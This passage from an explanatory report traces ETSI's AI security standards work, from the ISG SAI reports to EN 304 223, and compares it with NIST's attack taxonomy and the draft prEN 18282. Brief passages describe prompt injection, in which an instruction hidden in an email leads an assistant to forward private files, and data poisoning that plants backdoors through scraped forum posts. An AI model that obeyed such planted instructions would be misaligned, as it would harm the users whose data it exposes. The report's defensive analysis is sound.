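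The 2022 edition used a potato to illustrate the boundary between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system that could classify the potato as a tuber but not connect it with food would be narrow. A system that could do both, and could learn about other uses such as printing, "may suggest AGI". Any ordinary chatbot now passes this test. The 2025 edition uses the example only to show that an ontology of plants may have no link to one of foods.

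### NIST's draft of November 2026

NIST has been revising its taxonomy faster. On 9 November 2026, Oprea and Vassilev, with three co-authors, published a draft of the next edition, open for comments until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations, and includes a new index of such attacks.

The draft is a taxonomy in ETSI's sense, not an ontology. It arranges attacks in a hierarchy by type of machine learning, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Its keywords include evasion, data poisoning and privacy breach, which roughly match ETSI's "do", "learn" and "reveal". They also include abuse, which in NIST's earlier editions meant turning a working system to the attacker's own purposes. ETSI has no separate heading for abuse.

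Agents show why the extra category is useful. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email forwards private files. This is prompt injection, which the 2025 ontology does not mention. It could come under "do", but ETSI defines that group as evasion, where the model gives an incorrect output. Here the assistant may have interpreted the instruction correctly and carried it out without error, but it should not have obeyed the attacker.

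ETSI requires users of its specification to model a hostile AI agent as a threat agent, while NIST's draft concentrates on agents as targets. A security team needs both views, since an agent that an attacker has taken over is both a target and a threat agent. ETSI's triples could express this well, but NIST's index is more practical for naming and looking up a particular attack.

NIST's and ETSI's terms for AI itself have also diverged. The abstract of the 2025 edition by Oprea and Vassilev used "AI", but NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, in an otherwise matching sentence. The keywords still include chatbots and large language models, so the new term covers ordinary systems. ETSI, however, reserves "artificial super intelligence" for systems far beyond human ability in a comprehensive range of fields.

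### The remaining reports

The group published five more reports before it closed:

- *The role of hardware in security of AI* (GR SAI 006, March 2022) covers how chips and other hardware can protect AI systems or expose them to attack.
- *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (GR SAI 009, February 2023) describes how the hardware and basic software that run AI can protect models and data.
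- *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (GR SAI 007, March 2023) sets out steps that developers can take to make a system's workings open to examination.
- *Proofs of Concepts Framework* (GR SAI 013, March 2023) explains how several organisations can jointly demonstrate a security idea.
- *Automated Manipulation of Multimedia Identity Representations* (GR SAI 011, June 2023) deals with deepfakes.

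The group planned work on security testing but never published a report on it. The new committee adopted the group's work programme, as Cadzow (2025) noted in a talk, and published a report on testing in 2024.

The deepfake report was the group's main work on the use of AI in attacks. It describes how software can put one person's face on another's body, make a face copy someone else's expressions, imitate a voice, or generate text. It considers dangers such as fooling systems that recognise people by face or voice, tricking employees into making payments, and spreading false statements in a public figure's name. It also proposes technical and organisational defences and discusses their limits. For example, a company can require a second person to approve large transfers, which works however convincing the fake voice is. Detection software is less dependable because it often fails on fakes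 made with methods that were absent from its training data. The ontology adds that public awareness of deepfakes does some harm in itself, since people can no longer rely on video as proof.

The group produced very little on AI for defence, the third part of its remit, and none of its nine reports is mainly about it. The problem statement describes one malware detector, and the ontology has a class for AI countermeasures with a few short examples. Defenders now use AI to find flaws in source code and analyse network traffic, but GAO found no widely accepted criteria for assessing how well generative AI performs in attack or defence.

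## The technical committee of 2023 and the European Standard of 2025

In March 2023 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a review of the standards available for securing AI. The review called ISG SAI "a pre-standardisation group" whose reports could prepare the ground for detailed standards if they were needed.

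The review praised the group but gave it a small part in the EU's plans. An annex matched 21 ETSI documents, published or planned, to the requirements of the draft AI Act, the EU's law on AI, and none came from ISG SAI. A likely explanation is the rule that kept ISGs away from work the Commission had requested. An oversight is very unlikely, because the consultancy of Scott Cadzow, who contributed to the review, had helped to found the group. The informative status of the group's reports doesn't explain the omission either, because 16 of the 21 documents were also reports.

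Bezombes and colleagues argued that AI is essentially software, so general security standards would cover many of its risks if someone explained how to apply them. But they found gaps in tracing data and AI components through their life cycle, in metrics and tests for machine learning, and in the skills of auditors. Defences against poisoning and evasion still needed research and were too immature to standardise fully.

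### From group to committee

On 17 October 2023 ETSI (2023) announced that the group would become a permanent technical committee, TC SAI. The group's members had been banned from doing work requested by the Commission. The change lifted this ban, so they could contribute to standards for the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act (on the security of products with digital elements) and NIS2 (a directive on the security of important services).

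The committee held its kick-off meeting on 4 December and elected Cadzow as chair. It adopted 11 work items, according to ETSI (2023). Some continued the group's unfinished work, such as reports on tracing AI models and on collaborative AI. Others were new, including one on critical security controls and one on the organisations active in AI security. The committee also planned technical specifications on computing platforms and on the ontology.

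The committee kept the three parts of the 2019 remit and added the effects of AI on society. In his talk *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI*, Cadzow (2024) said that the "S" in SAI now stood for secure, safe, societal and suitable. For example, ETSI wanted the committee to protect people whom AI-generated content might target. According to ETSI's *TC SAI* page, the committee also advises other ETSI groups and responds to EU policy requests.

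Cadzow left ethics out because a requirement in a standard has to be unambiguous and testable, and he thought it unlikely that anyone could write such a requirement for ethics. The committee nevertheless promises standards for the "safe, ethical deployment of AI systems" in its flyer (ETSI).

### The reissued reports

The committee reissued the group's four main reports between July 2024 and March 2025. *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025) is the source for three of the dates below.

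| Subject | Group's version | Committee's version | Date | Force of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | GR SAI 004 | TR 104 221 | January 2025 | Explanation only |
| Mitigations | GR SAI 005 | TR 104 222 | July 2024 | Explanation only |
| Data supply chain | GR SAI 002 | TR 104 048 | January 2025 | Explanation only |
| Threat ontology | GR SAI 001 | TS 104 050 | March 2025 | Can contain requirements |

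The problem statement changed little apart from its assessment of how common serious attacks are, although Cadzow described the inherited documents as "updated and reworked". The ontology changed more and became a specification. The mitigation and data reports kept their titles and still set no requirements. A company could not hold a supplier to a minimum level of AI security by citing any of these three reports.

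### From a British code to a European Standard

The committee took its minimum requirements from government guidance. In 2023 Britain's NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published guidelines for developing secure AI systems, with the support of agencies from many other countries. In February 2024 Cadzow announced a plan to turn the guidelines' principles into an ETSI specification. The British government also drew up a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security and consulted on it worldwide that year.

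ETSI published the result as TS 104 223 in April 2025. National standards bodies considered it from 8 September to 8 December, when ETSI adopted it as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The British trade association techUK confirms in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the standard derives from both British documents. The text still refers to the code in one place, where ETSI explains that it defined end-users as a group because "the voluntary Code" gives others duties towards them, but ETSI does not identify that code.

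The standard's 25 references include none of the group's four main reports or their reissues. The only ETSI documents it cites are two companions to the standard. The principle on evaluating threats refers readers to NIST's taxonomy of attacks, although ETSI had published its own ontology for this purpose. Other references include frameworks from Google, Amazon, Cisco and OpenAI.

This suggests that the standard has its institutional origins in the group but was not based on the group's reports. The committee that wrote it grew out of the group, and the NCSC belonged to the group from the start, so some ideas may have passed between them informally. The standard and the group's 2021 recommendations both include hashes, logs and limited access, but these are common security measures that the NCSC did not need ETSI's reports to think of.

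### Thirteen principles and three main roles

The standard contains 13 principles, each with several numbered provisions. ETSI uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. An organisation that claims to follow the standard has to meet the requirements that apply to it, but can depart from recommendations. In the table and example below, "must" replaces ETSI's "shall".

| Phase | Principles | A requirement | A recommendation |
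|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Give the AI system only the access to other systems that it needs | Make its outputs easy for people to assess |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | Test every model for security before releasing it | Use independent testers |
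| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Tell users how the system will use and store their data | Help users during and after an incident |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | Provide security updates where possible | Treat a major update as a new model and test it again |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Securely delete the relevant data when retiring a model | None |

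Most duties fall on three kinds of organisation. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy and maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and are responsible for their integrity. One organisation can have several of these roles. For example, a company that builds a model for its own use is both a developer and a system operator.

The standard covers AI systems meant for real use, including generative AI, and leaves out systems that academics build only for research. Its text is careless in places. One provision refers readers to the clause on infrastructure for rules on open-source models, but that clause has none. The standard also says operators should support "affected entities" after an incident, but defines these as people and technologies that AI systems do *not* directly affect.

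### An example with scraped data

Suppose an insurer downloads a language model, trains it further on text scraped from consumer forums, and uses it to answer customers' questions. It has all three roles, because it adapts the model, deploys it and controls the forum data. Among other things, the standard asks the following of it:

1. Before using the downloaded model, the insurer must assess its security risks and re-run evaluations on it. If the model is poorly documented, the insurer must justify its choice in writing.
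2. When it scrapes the forums, it must document where the data came from, how it obtained them and how it uses them in the model. It should record at least the source, such as the address of each page, and the date and time.
3. It must check and clean the data.
4. It must test the system before deployment.
5. If it supplies parts of the model to others, it must publish cryptographic hashes so that they can check that the parts are authentic.
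6. Once the system is running, it must log what the system and its users do. It should analyse these logs for signs of poisoning and other problems.

Suppose someone discovers months later that an attacker planted poisoned posts on one of the forums during a particular week. If the insurer recorded addresses and dates, it can check whether it scraped those pages. If it recorded only the forums' names and its scraping method, it cannot check, though it may have met the requirement. A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, so the insurer needs records of individual pages, which ETSI recommends but does not require. The provisions on logs have the same weakness, since an operator could meet the requirement by keeping logs that nobody reads.

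ETSI justifies the record-keeping by noting that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". This is more realistic than the group's hope in 2021 that poisoned data would stand out from normal data. But the records help only if someone reports the attack.

The requirement on hashes also has a gap, because it covers the parts of a model that a developer gives to others but does not mention training data. Hashes of the finished model would not reveal the lapsed-domain attack that the NSA and its partners described. Another provision requires organisations to be able to authenticate their assets. They could do this for training data by hashing it, but the provision leaves the choice of method to them.

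### Legal standing in December 2026

National standards bodies had until 31 March 2026 to announce EN 304 223, and until 30 September to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The standard remains voluntary for companies.

The 2025 standard is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act or any other EU law. Its foreword mentions no Commission request, and it has no annex linking its provisions to a law. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for the Estonian edition lists the related directives or regulations as "None" (EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025)). There is therefore no basis for citing it in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard.

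The Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, and in May 2025 Cadzow acknowledged that ETSI "has not been invited" to respond. ETSI had created the committee largely to work on such requests, and had named the AI Act in the headline of its announcement. The group's new status made it eligible for the work but did not guarantee a request from the Commission.

The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC on AI, JTC 21, is writing its own cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. National bodies could comment on the draft from 7 May 2026, with the consultation due to close on 6 July, according to ISS's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a notice from the Serbian standards body. The draft itself, CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), differs from ETSI's standard in several ways:

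| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 (draft of May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | ETSI TC SAI | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 |
| Systems covered | AI systems meant for deployment | High-risk AI systems; others may use it |
| Security covered | Threats to AI and general security practice | Threats specific to AI only |
| Main arrangement | Phases of the life cycle | Identifying risks, then measures for each type of attack |
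| Purpose in law | None stated | To support Article 15(5) of the AI Act |

Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use or performance by exploiting weaknesses. High-risk systems include those that help run critical infrastructure or control borders. JTC 21 sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. It also plans tests for resistance to poisoning and criteria for passing them. Its measures are arranged by attack, which makes them closer to the group's mitigation report than EN 304 223 is. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, developers may use other measures but must justify this in their technical documentation.

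Some AI Act standards are further along. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited EN 18286, a standard on quality management for high-risk AI (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had decided to let AI Act standards skip the final vote if the consultation went well, holding comments for the next edition.

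Companies also have more time to prepare. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for one large class of high-risk systems, including those under Article 15, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. Until then, developers of these systems have no Article 15 duties that a harmonised standard could help them show they have met.

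ETSI does have a formal role in the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Commission asked all three European standards organisations in February 2025 for standards to support the Act. In August 2026 ETSI released 17 drafts for comment, covering products such as browsers, routers, password managers and connected toys. None is specifically for AI systems, judging by the list in Poireault (2026), *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*. ETSI keeps the drafts in the folder of its general cybersecurity committee, TC CYBER, which suggests that TC SAI is not leading this work, though the two committees cooperate on other subjects.

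### Guidance, testing and uptake

ETSI wrote two companions to the standard. One is an implementation guide, TR 104 128, which gives examples of how to meet the provisions and discusses different types of AI system, including open-source models. The guide is a Technical Report, so a company can follow the standard in ways other than those in its examples.

The other companion, TS 104 216, is meant to show assessors how to check a system against the standard. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK, so ETSI released the requirements before it had finished the method for testing compliance. Some of the requirements especially need such a method. For instance, developers and operators must ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but the standard does not specify which attacks, how strong they may be or how often a system may fail. No known defence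 stops all such attacks. Cadzow had excluded ethics because requirements must be testable, but this requirement is not testable on its own either.

Evidence of uptake comes mostly from public bodies. Estonia adopted the standard at the end of 2025 and Slovenia in 2026, but membership rules oblige national bodies to do this, so their adoption is little evidence that companies use it. Britain's technology ministry has gone further by promoting the standard to industry, and the government plans to align its own code with it. The code and the standard have influenced each other, which should make it easier for companies to work in both Britain and the EU.

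By mid-2026 the committee had also published security requirements for AI computing platforms, one of the specifications it had planned at its first meeting. A two-part document on incident reporting gives organisations a common way to describe AI incidents and share information about them. Another document, which falls under the societal part of the new remit, covers harm from generative AI, including deepfakes, disinformation and breaches of copyright.

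### Claims and criticism

In a January 2026 press release, ETSI promoted EN 304 223 as a "first globally applicable European Standard" for AI cybersecurity. Anyone in the world can apply it, but only the national bodies that take part in the European system have to adopt it. ETSI (2026) also quoted Cadzow as saying that organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design. The standard, however, states that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after organisations apply controls.

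A more serious objection concerns duplication. In 2023 Bezombes and colleagues warned that it would be "inefficient and even counterproductive" for cybersecurity experts and AI experts to produce separate sets of standards for the same qualities. They also strongly discouraged "negative competition" among the European standards organisations. A company that sells high-risk AI may have to deal with two overlapping documents, EN 304 223 and prEN 18282, only one of which is meant to help it show that it complies with the AI Act.

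Cadzow, who co-wrote that warning, defended ETSI's separate work in 2025, arguing that it was "still valid to the AI Act" because the committee's comparison (TR 104 065) had matched TS 104 223 to most of the Act's requirements. A company could use this comparison to help explain its security measures to a regulator, but would still have to show that those measures meet the law.

The official process for writing AI standards has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the drafting of harmonised AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Her request concerns the bodies the Commission commissioned to write those standards, so it does not cover EN 304 223, which anyone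 can download from ETSI for free.
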